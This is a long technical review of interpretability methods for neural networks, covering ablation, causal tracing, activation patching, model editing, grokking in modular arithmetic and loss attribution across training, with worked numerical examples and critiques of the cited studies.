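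The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", the right closing bracket is ")". A standard algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the newest on top, and always closes the top one. The main experiments used four types of bracket nested up to 16 deep. The trained model gave the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

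Ji and colleagues zeroed each component, then restored components one by one to a damaged model until it regained 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. Using probes and further interventions, they assigned 26 components to five stages. The first layer encodes the current token, and layers 1 to 5 (counting from zero) update the stack. Several later attention heads read the required bracket type, an MLP in layer 11 converts it into a closing bracket, and the last three MLPs adjust the prediction.

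Probing only the finished model would have given a misleading history. On strings with two types of bracket, a linear probe explained 86% of the variance in nesting depth before any training. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and an untrained attention head roughly averages over earlier tokens, which probably makes this count easy to recover. For the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket, the probe explained 3% of the variance at the start, 56% at step 2,000 and 68% at the end, so training did make this information readable.

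Ji and colleagues tested whether the model uses the stack by fitting a 24-dimensional subspace for six stack positions and four bracket types. They then removed it from the outputs of the five MLPs and three heads that write the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing the subspace fitted on artificial strings also lowered accuracy on brackets in natural text, from 83.6% to 58.2%.

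The measured effect of a single component depended on the metric. Removing the stack directions from the layer-2 MLP alone reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 18%. But accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, so this MLP would look irrelevant to the stack if accuracy were the only metric.

The eight heads in the first layer give the clearest evidence about jointness. Ji and colleagues zeroed them one at a time and all together at six checkpoints:

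| Training step | Sum of the eight single effects | Effect of removing all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| 8,000 | −0.08 | 1.38 |
| 27,000 | −0.06 | 2.38 |
| 32,000 | 0.078 | 2.80 |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 2.79 |
| 143,000 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

At step 32,000, removing components one at a time would have missed almost all of the effect of removing them together. Some single removals helped and others hurt, but even their absolute effects add up to only 0.46. By the end, the single effects accounted for 85% of the joint effect. The intact model's preference for the right bracket was nearly the same at both checkpoints (3.55 and 3.54), so that score did not reveal the reorganisation.

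The degree of jointness therefore changes during training, so a set of components can be called joint or separable only at a particular checkpoint. A study of the finished model can't show how the components depended on one another when the skill was forming.

Other parts of the circuit were also unstable. On the two-bracket task, one layer-7 head contributed 0.28 to the preference at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 removing it *improved* the score by 0.24. A neighbouring head was contributing positively by step 3,000 and continued to do so to the end. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the preference fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end. Because the computation was partly moving between heads, tracking only one head would have wrongly suggested that the model was gaining and losing a skill.

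### Why a component's own weights may not explain its role

The Shapley split that Ji and colleagues computed assigned only about a fifth of the changes in a component's sensitivity to the component's own weights. Their measure of sensitivity, the quantity that the split divides, is the Fisher trace, A. If every weight in a component moves by a small random amount of typical size r, measured relative to the weights' usual size, the model's predictions shift on average by

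KL ≈ r²A

where KL is the divergence between the old and new predictions.

Heads and MLPs differ in ways the overall shares don't show. For a typical head, downstream weights accounted for 50% of a change in A and upstream weights for 24%. For a typical MLP, upstream weights accounted for 92% and downstream weights for 6%. The component's own weights pushed in the direction of the overall change only 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

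Changes in A correlated with changes in ablation effects, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step. But pairing a component's A with the typical component's ablation effect gave 0.50, so most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. For the first-layer heads, changes in the sum of their eight traces correlated with changes in the summed effects of ablating each head alone (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Adding up sensitivities misses redundancy, just as adding up single ablations does.

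The split therefore can't explain why the eight heads became less redundant. Their weights may have changed, or later layers may have begun to use their outputs differently. To find out, one could combine the heads from step 32,000 with the rest of the final network, and the final heads with the rest of the network from step 32,000, then repeat the single and joint ablations in each hybrid.

### Counterweights and the size of an ablation

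Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair, usually understood as other components compensating for one that fails, is an effect that was already present before the failure.

Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts three tenths of whatever the core adds, so the score is 7. Removing the core lowers the score by 7 instead of 10, because the later neuron's −3 disappears too. The later neuron is still following the same rule, but its contribution rises from −3 to 0, which looks like a repair. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

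A counterweight also produces an interaction. Removing the earlier neuron alone lowers the score by 7, removing the later one alone raises it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 7. The two single effects add up to a fall of 4, so the joint fall is 3 larger than their sum, even though nothing has switched on. An excess like the one in GPT-2 small is therefore compatible with either account.

To tell them apart, one can weaken the core gradually. A backup that switches on should stay flat up to some point and then rise, while a counterweight should respond in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. If a core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

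a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when the neuron takes the value it normally has for the other statement.

On this scale, conventional ablations land in odd places. Take a neuron whose activation is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, with an average of 4 over the whole dataset:

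| Neuron set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value (8 or 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset average (4) | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Zero | −1.67 | 1.67 |

Setting this neuron to zero makes the true statement look falser than its false partner normally does and exaggerates the signal for the false one, so it doesn't remove the neuron's signal. Two ablation studies can therefore report different amounts of self-repair because they disturbed the network by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

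In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later direction r supported the verdict at different doses, and fitted

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is the slope, negative for a counterweight and positive for a "relay" that passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a direction's range.

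The size of the slope also correlated with how closely a direction's input weights matched the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests a connection that exists before any ablation. But the match correlated about as well with the direction's ordinary effect in the undamaged model, so it is not specific to repair.

The response is linear in dose only within the range of normal activations, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that two intermediate doses can't rule out other smooth curves. They also picked directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical of these models.

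They found similar behaviour in the name circuit of GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

Gong and colleagues' data fit this reading well. They scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter and measured the average damage from removing a backup at each step. The values were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, which is almost exactly a straight line, although an average over eight heads could hide several that switch on at different points. Unlike the later neuron in the example above, the backups support the right name even in the intact model. The formula allows for this, because a head with a large own_r and a negative slope supports the answer at every dose and supports it more as the core weakens.

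On this account, the name movers and backups are still joint, because removing all eleven does almost twice the damage that the single removals predict. But it becomes doubtful that the backups stay inactive until other heads fail. The heads outside the backup group, which stopped opposing the right name when the name movers were removed, look even more like counterweights.

For Pythia-1B, the size of the ablation is the bigger concern, although Ji and colleagues did find possible counterweights, since removing the answer-related directions from any one of the last three MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. The evidence that the redundancy of the first-layer heads changes comes from zero ablation. The heads' usual outputs may have grown or shifted between steps 32,000 and 143,000, in which case setting them to zero would change them by a different amount at each checkpoint. Removing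 eight heads also disturbs later layers more than removing one, perhaps enough that those layers no longer respond linearly. A fairer comparison would use pairs of strings that differ in a single bracket, and move the heads' outputs the same fraction of the way towards their outputs on the partner string at both checkpoints, singly and together.

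## What causal tracing and activation patching show

Causal tracing takes a run in which the network has lost the answer, restores one internal state, and measures how much of the answer returns, whereas ablation removes something from a working network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where language models recall facts. It is good at finding states that carry an answer. Researchers have also used it to infer where a network stores a fact and where to edit it, but the evidence for those uses is much weaker.

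### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing runs one model on one prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter saves every internal state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that encode the subject, "The Space Needle", and leaves the other words intact.
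3. In the restored run, the model gets the same noise, but at one layer and one token position the experimenter overwrites its state with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.6, that state's indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the probability that the noise removed.

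Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) completed correctly. They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Much weaker noise did too little damage for the method to work. Restoring states in two places recovered much of the loss. The first was the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The second was the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost on average, although a figure in the paper's appendix implies about 6.5.

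Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs or attention alone. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring ten attention layers recovered 1.6. They also restored a state while keeping the later MLPs at that token fixed to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. They concluded that the middle MLPs take in a subject's name and add stored information about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

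The ten MLPs together recovered much of the answer and singly almost none, but this does not establish that they act jointly, because measuring effects in probability can produce the same pattern when contributions are independent. Suppose each of ten layers adds 0.8 to the log-odds of "Seattle". Starting from a probability of 0.001, restoring one layer raises it to 0.002, while restoring all ten raises it to 0.75. The contributions add exactly in log-odds, but the single effects on probability sum to only 0.012. Testing whether the layers interact would require restoring them singly and together and comparing the changes in log-odds.

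### Sufficient, necessary and stored

If restoring one state brings the answer back, that state was sufficient in that corrupted run, with the other words of the prompt intact. The clean run might still produce the answer without it, as in the earlier example where either of two attention heads can supply "Paris". *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a companion to Khemais's paper on interactions between layers, proves that such cases exist for any method that patches or ablates one component at a time.

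A state can also be sufficient to recover the answer without being where the model stores the fact. Restoring all the clean input vectors for "The Space Needle" undoes the noise completely, but those vectors encode the landmark's name rather than its city. The state at layer 15 is the sum of everything earlier layers added at that position. It may already contain the city, or only a clean version of the name that later layers can use to look up the city. Restoring it would recover the answer either way. Tracing identifies an activation, but the lasting record of the fact is in the weights.

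### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues tested their account with ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP's weight matrix so that the subject's name retrieves a new answer. Edits in the middle layers worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase and colleagues checked this inference fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, in separate edits at nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability towards 1. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

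Part of that result is a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so a trace had little left to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for the trace to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer from a noised prompt, the task most like tracing.

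They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If layer 15 adds 5 to the score for Seattle, an edit at layer 5 that adds 8 to the score for Paris can change the answer to Paris without changing layer 15's weights. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer is a good place to change the answer, but the original fact may be stored elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. It presents a case where the edits look like strong evidence for the location even though the localisation clearly fails.

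An edited fact can also take a different route to the output. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a tool for inspecting edits, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) translated GPT-2 XL's intermediate states into words. Before an edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the leading continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", led from layer 24. This is one example, but it suggests that the edit added a shortcut without revising the process that had produced the old answer.

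Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt moves the layer that tracing picks:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

They offer these as case studies, without statistics, and report that the results mostly fell in a similar region. The method restores ten layers at a time, so a shift of four is small. Windows centred on layers 12 and 16 share six layers, while those centred on 12 and 20 share two. Tracing can support a claim about a region of the network better than a claim about one layer. The difference was larger for the mathematical rules that Wang and colleagues traced, where the formula and the worked numbers peaked about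 ten layers apart.

Park and Jo (2026) found in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the relation between tracing and editing depends on the model. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared editing success with the average trace. The rank correlation across layers was .98 in LLaDA but .33 in Dream, where edits worked well far beyond the layers with the strongest traces.

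The .98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' result, because Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. If middle layers are good for both tracing and editing on average, the correlation across layers can be high even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

### Patching and ablating the same circuit

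Khemais compared patching with ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the name task whose circuit Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small. Each test used two prompts, A and B, that reversed which of two people gave something to the other, so the correct name changed. Khemais searched 336 attention heads and 28 MLPs for up to six whose outputs, when copied from prompt A into prompt B, made the model answer as it had on A. Khemais then set the same components to zero on both prompts and measured how much of the difference between the model's answers remained. The last column below compares the recovery from patching with the effect of zeroing on prompt A.

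| Names | Answer recovered by patching | Difference left after zeroing | Gap between patching and zeroing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 100% | 25% | 0.68 |
| Alice, Bob | 96% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Sarah, Tom | 100% | 17% | 0.55 |
| Anna, Mike | 100% | 76% | 0.85 |
| Lucy, Sam | 67% | 40% | 0.22 |

For the name pair Anna and Mike, patching recovered the whole answer, but zeroing the same components left three quarters of the difference in place. The components were therefore sufficient but mostly unnecessary. The sample is only five pairs of names on one task in one model, and Khemais calls the results mixed. The search also selected components only by how well patching worked, which makes a gap between the patching and zeroing results more likely.

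Even without redundancy, the two operations measure different quantities. Patching a component from A into B changes the score by the difference between its outputs on the two prompts. Zeroing it on A removes its whole output there. If outputs simply add to the score:

| Output on A | Output on B | Patching A's output into B | Zeroing on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | +1 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 | −4 |
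| 3 | −3 | +6 | −3 |

The first component strongly affects the score but differs little between the prompts. A fairer comparison would replace its output on A with its output on B, which would lower the score by 1, the same size as the patch's effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this kind of swap between real inputs an interchange intervention, and note that other researchers call it activation patching or resampling ablation. If patching A into B and B into A still had effects of different sizes, the difference would be due to interactions.

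Khemais did find interactions between heads and MLPs. Three of the five circuits contained both, and in each of these Khemais zeroed one head and one MLP, separately and together. The interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the size of the two separate effects. The circuits also varied with the names. One head appeared in all five circuits and another in four, but most of the other 16 components appeared in only one.

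Patching and ablation can agree more closely on average than on individual prompts. In Park and Jo's two diffusion models, zeroing ten MLPs at a time gave nearly the same layer profile as tracing, with correlations of .95 and .98. Even when both methods pick out the same layers, they can disagree about how much the model depends on a component for a given prompt.

### States that the network never reaches

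Every restored run combines a clean state at one position with noised states around it, and the network may never produce that combination on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily interventions can create unnatural states. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Some swap of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In real models, Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

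A departure is harmless if the next layer ignores the direction in which the state has moved. But an unnatural state can produce the expected answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units that answers A if their activities sum to more than zero. On natural inputs, the first or second unit detects A, and the third is always silent. They computed the average difference between A states and B states and added it to a B state. The sum rose to 0.5, as high as for a natural A state, and the answer changed to A, but all of the 0.5 came from the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would have concluded that the patch had worked through the units that normally detect A.

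The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives A when a number supplied by the context is low, but at 0.8 it gives a third answer, C, which natural states don't produce at that value. A patch that passes every test on one set of prompts may fail on another.

Grant and colleagues propose a penalty for methods that learn which directions to patch. If ĥ is the patched state and h* is the average of natural states that have the values the patch is meant to set, the penalty is

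½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to classes outside the training set.

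Grant and colleagues describe this as a first step, because states closer to natural ones can still activate a hidden route. An average of natural states can also be unnatural. In their three-unit network, the average of the two A states scores exactly zero, so the network wouldn't classify it as A. The penalty doesn't apply to standard causal tracing, which learns no directions. A simpler precaution for causal tracing is to replace the noise with a real alternative, such as the name of another landmark. This makes the corrupted run natural, although the restored run is still a mixture.

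### Tracing a change between two models

Tracing a fine-tuned model shows where it carries an answer, but the trace might have been the same before fine-tuning. Attributing a change to part of the network therefore requires tracing the model both before and after fine-tuning, or patching activations between the two versions.

Park and Jo compared several models before and after further training. One pair was Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and Dream, which was trained from Qwen2.5's weights to fill in blanks. In both, they traced recall mainly to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. But on facts about which the two models were about equally confident, Dream's strongest effect was only 41 to 72% of Qwen2.5's, which suggests that recall had become more spread out. In another pair, GPT-2 medium and a diffusion model trained from it, the strongest effect moved from the last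 token of the subject to the first. Edits to the diffusion model still worked best at the last token, with 91% success compared with 62% at the first.

A shift in a peak is weak evidence of change if the comparison uses only one wording per fact. In Benz and colleagues' examples, rewording a fact moved the peak by four to eight layers with no change to the weights. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires several wordings of each fact, and the shift between checkpoints has to exceed the variation between wordings.

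Patching activations from one model into another tests more directly whether the changed states affect the answer. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this by putting the original model's activations into the model they had trained on bad medical advice. Such patches can also measure the interaction between changes in early and late layers. Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 0 to 10. Feeding the tuned model's states at a middle layer into the original model's later layers gives 2, and the reverse swap gives 3. The interaction is 10 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 5, so half the gain requires both the tuned early layers and the tuned late ones. If the swap covers every token position, it is equivalent to grafting the early layers' weights from one model into the other. Either way, the late layers may receive states unlike any they received in training, and part of the 5 could come from that mismatch.

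Neither method identifies what in the training caused the change. Dream differs from Qwen2.5 in having a new training objective, bidirectional attention, and much more training. Any of these could have spread out the recall. The tracing procedure also differed, because Park and Jo had to append eight blanks to each of Dream's prompts. To isolate the effect of the objective, one could train another copy of Qwen2.5 on the same text for equally long with its original objective, then trace that copy too.

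## Breaking the course of training into separate changes

Comparing Qwen2.5 with Dream doesn't show how the model changed in between. Checkpoints saved during training let researchers check whether a skill appeared all at once or developed from parts that appeared at different times. The clearest answers come from small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers can work out the full final algorithm and then look for its parts in earlier checkpoints.

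### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delay in generalising "grokking".

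The trained network represents each number as a position on a circle. At frequency k, the number n is at kn/113 of a full turn, ignoring whole turns, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. At frequency 14, for example, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 20 is at 54/113. Their sum is 98/113, the position of 7.

The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry, with w = 2πk/113:

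cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours on the circle. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, scores 1 at frequency 14, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 gets a total of 5, while 15 gets only 1.40.

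Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. The division also appears inside the network, where 433 of the 512 MLP neurons mostly follow a single frequency.

### A sudden jump with a gradual history

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. Their *restricted loss* is calculated with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it measures how well the circular algorithm would do alone. Their *excluded loss* is calculated on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing the five should disable the circular algorithm but leave the memorised answers intact.

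| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network learned most of the circular algorithm while its test loss was flat. The sudden improvement in test loss came later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

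Two gradual changes can produce a jump like this. Suppose that on an unseen pair, memorisation adds 8 to the score of a wrong answer, and the new circuit eventually adds 6 to the score of the right one. The right answer starts 8 behind, is still 2 behind once the circuit has formed, and leads by 6 only after the memorisation has gone. Removing the memorisation without building the circuit would leave a tie. The two changes have separable effects on the lead, because 6 and 8 sum to the total change of 14. But nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from their interaction, because neither change alone reliably produces the right answer.

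Even if the effects of the two changes add up, the second may happen because of the first. The training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Until the network has another way to answer the training pairs, removing the memorised answers would raise the loss. Once the circuit can answer them, weight decay can remove the memorisation without raising the loss much. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking considerably, and that the network didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

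Barez and colleagues describe a later theory by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. The theory correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data. In semi-grokking, a network generalises only partly. These predictions could have turned out wrong, so their success is stronger evidence than the three phases alone.

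Restricted and excluded loss both depend on the final frequencies, so nobody can compute them until training has finished. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen. The measures could also miss a mechanism that helped for a while and then disappeared, since it would leave no trace in the finished algorithm.

### Frequencies that compete

A network that adds modulo 59 has 29 possible frequencies, and its random starting weights contain a little of each. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied why training usually keeps only three to five. They compared the frequencies to species competing for limited resources, and found that networks with longer embedding vectors kept more frequencies.

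Frequencies that start out strong are more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues took ten starting embeddings and trained from each one 50 times, varying the rest of the network and the data. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When they changed the starting strength of one frequency by hand, it survived in nearly every run if it was much stronger than the others, and rarely if it was much weaker. Starting strength is therefore probably a cause of survival and not just correlated with it.

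Early growth matters too, although the evidence is weaker. A classifier that used each frequency's strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will survive would be 86% accurate, so 83.8% is impressive only if the classifier's data contained similar numbers of frequencies that survived and died.

The task also requires several of the surviving frequencies together. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency, the network couldn't do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. The scores from different frequencies add, as in the network that adds modulo 113, but the loss depends on how far the right answer's score is above those of all the wrong answers.

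To describe how the frequencies affect each other during training, Ding and colleagues fitted a linear equation to their strengths x:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij x_j + b_i

A positive α_ij means that frequency j helps frequency i grow, and a negative one means that it slows its growth. The equation matched the recorded curves well even when most of the coefficients were zero, with some pairs collaborating and others competing. If the equation were exact, strengthening two frequencies at the start would change the final strengths by the sum of the two separate effects, so the frequencies would influence each other without interacting in the strict sense. But a good fit to smooth curves doesn't establish that one frequency suppresses another. Testing that would require strengthening frequency j and checking whether frequency i shrinks by the predicted amount. The experiment that changed starting strengths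 tracked only whether the altered frequency survived.

Competition also makes deletions harder to interpret. Deleting frequency 14 from Nanda and colleagues' finished network damages it, which shows that the finished network needs that frequency. It does not show that the network needed frequency 14 to learn to add. If that frequency had started out too weak to survive, another might have taken its place, and the network might have learned to add just as well.

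### Few directions, but no simple matrices

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on three calculations modulo 97 at once: x + y, x × y and x² + y². The calculations share the body of the network, but each has its own output layer. Xu trained networks of three sizes with five strengths of weight decay, and all 15 generalised.

Xu then tried to rebuild each trained network from a simplified version of the change in its weights. One method used principal component analysis on checkpoints from the whole run to find the directions along which the weights varied most. Another reduced the rank of the change to each weight matrix separately, and a third looked for patterns shared by all the matrices.

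| What Xu kept of the change | Average accuracy across the 15 networks |
|---|---|
| Five directions from the path of training | 94–99% |
| A rank-64 version of each matrix's change | 3–87% |
| Half of the patterns shared by the matrices | 1–11% |

Xu concludes that the network stores what it has learned in coordinated changes across all its matrices, and compares this to a hologram. But the success of the first method is weak evidence of coordination. Any trained network can be rebuilt exactly by moving from its starting weights in a single direction, along the straight line to its final weights. Directions taken from late checkpoints tend to lie close to this line. Each direction also contains a number for every weight, so storing five of them takes more space than storing the network.

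The first direction alone accounted for 90 to 97% of the variation along the path. This too is less striking than it seems, because even a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few principal components, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) prove in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They also found that the variance in the training of two image classifiers was distributed much as in a random walk with a steady drift.

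The failure of the matrix-by-matrix method is more informative. Keeping 50 components per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared size of the change, yet accuracy stayed at chance, so the small components matter. The changes could still be separable. If training changes 128 unrelated numbers along a matrix's diagonal, the change has full rank, even though each number could have changed alone. Xu also simplified all the matrices at once. Testing whether they depend on each other would require also simplifying each one alone and comparing the drops in accuracy.

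A change that is hard to compress after training may still have a simpler substitute, because compression tests only the particular solution that training found. Ward and colleagues restricted their update to rank one from the start of training, and it recovered most of the benefit of full fine-tuning.

When Xu removed any of the first three directions of the training path from the final weights, all three calculations broke. Xu then found ten directions to which the loss on addition was especially sensitive. Removing those lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but kept accuracy on the other two calculations within 1 point of normal. The same change can therefore be joint or largely separable, depending on how the weights are divided.

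Xu describes the second result as separation in activation space, but the experiment removed directions from the weights. Some of the separation may also come from the design of the network. Addition has its own output layer, and damage there can't affect multiplication. Xu measures separation with the index

(damage to the target − damage to the others) / (damage to the target + damage to the others)

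which exceeded 0.96 overall but fell to between 0.65 and 0.88 inside the shared body. At 0.65, the other calculations suffer about a fifth as much damage as the target.

So the learning of addition is not contained in one matrix, or in a simple part of each matrix, though it may still be local to certain combinations of weights.

### Giving each direction its share of the loss

Loss change allocation, which Janice Lan and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each weight the path credit described earlier, with the loss as the measure. If g_j is the gradient for weight j and Δ_j is how far the weight moves between two checkpoints, then

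L(after) − L(before) ≈ Σ_j g_j Δ_j

Each term is one weight's share, and a negative share means that the weight's movement lowered the loss.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, extended this method in two ways. Their version, POLCA, gives credit to directions that combine many weights, and it does so separately for each example. For an example x and a direction b, with g_x the gradient of the loss on that example, the credit for one interval is

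(b·g_x)(b·Δ) + ½ λ (b·Δ)²

where λ is the curvature of the example's loss along b, or how fast its slope changes.

The second term matters because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curves sharply. Suppose the loss along one direction is 5u², and training moves u from 1 to −1, across the minimum. The slope at the start is 10 and the step is −2, so the first term gives a fall of 20, but the loss is 5 at both points. The curvature is 10, so the second term adds 20 and corrects the error. In practice, though, the versions with and without the second term gave very similar results.

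POLCA leaves out the cross terms between directions, δ_AᵀHδ_B in the earlier notation, which measure how the directions interact over a small step. For an average loss, these terms vanish if all the directions are eigenvectors of its current Hessian. But Kangaslahti and colleagues took their directions from Hessians at different points in training, and each example's loss has its own Hessian, so the terms need not vanish. POLCA can show when movement along a direction helped an example, but not whether two directions helped only in combination.

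Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268 = 725, the tens digit of the answer depends on a 1 carried from 7 + 8, and the hundreds digit depends on a 1 carried from the tens. The researchers recorded the loss on 5,000 answer digits throughout training and grouped digits whose loss fell in a similar pattern.

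Grouping by the ordinary loss mostly recovered the position of the digit, since the model learned different positions at different times. It didn't recover carrying. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, hardly more than chance, because random digits produce a carry into the tens 45% of the time and into the hundreds 49.5%. Grouping by POLCA credit produced a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry.

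| Method | Carries in the best group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation for single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
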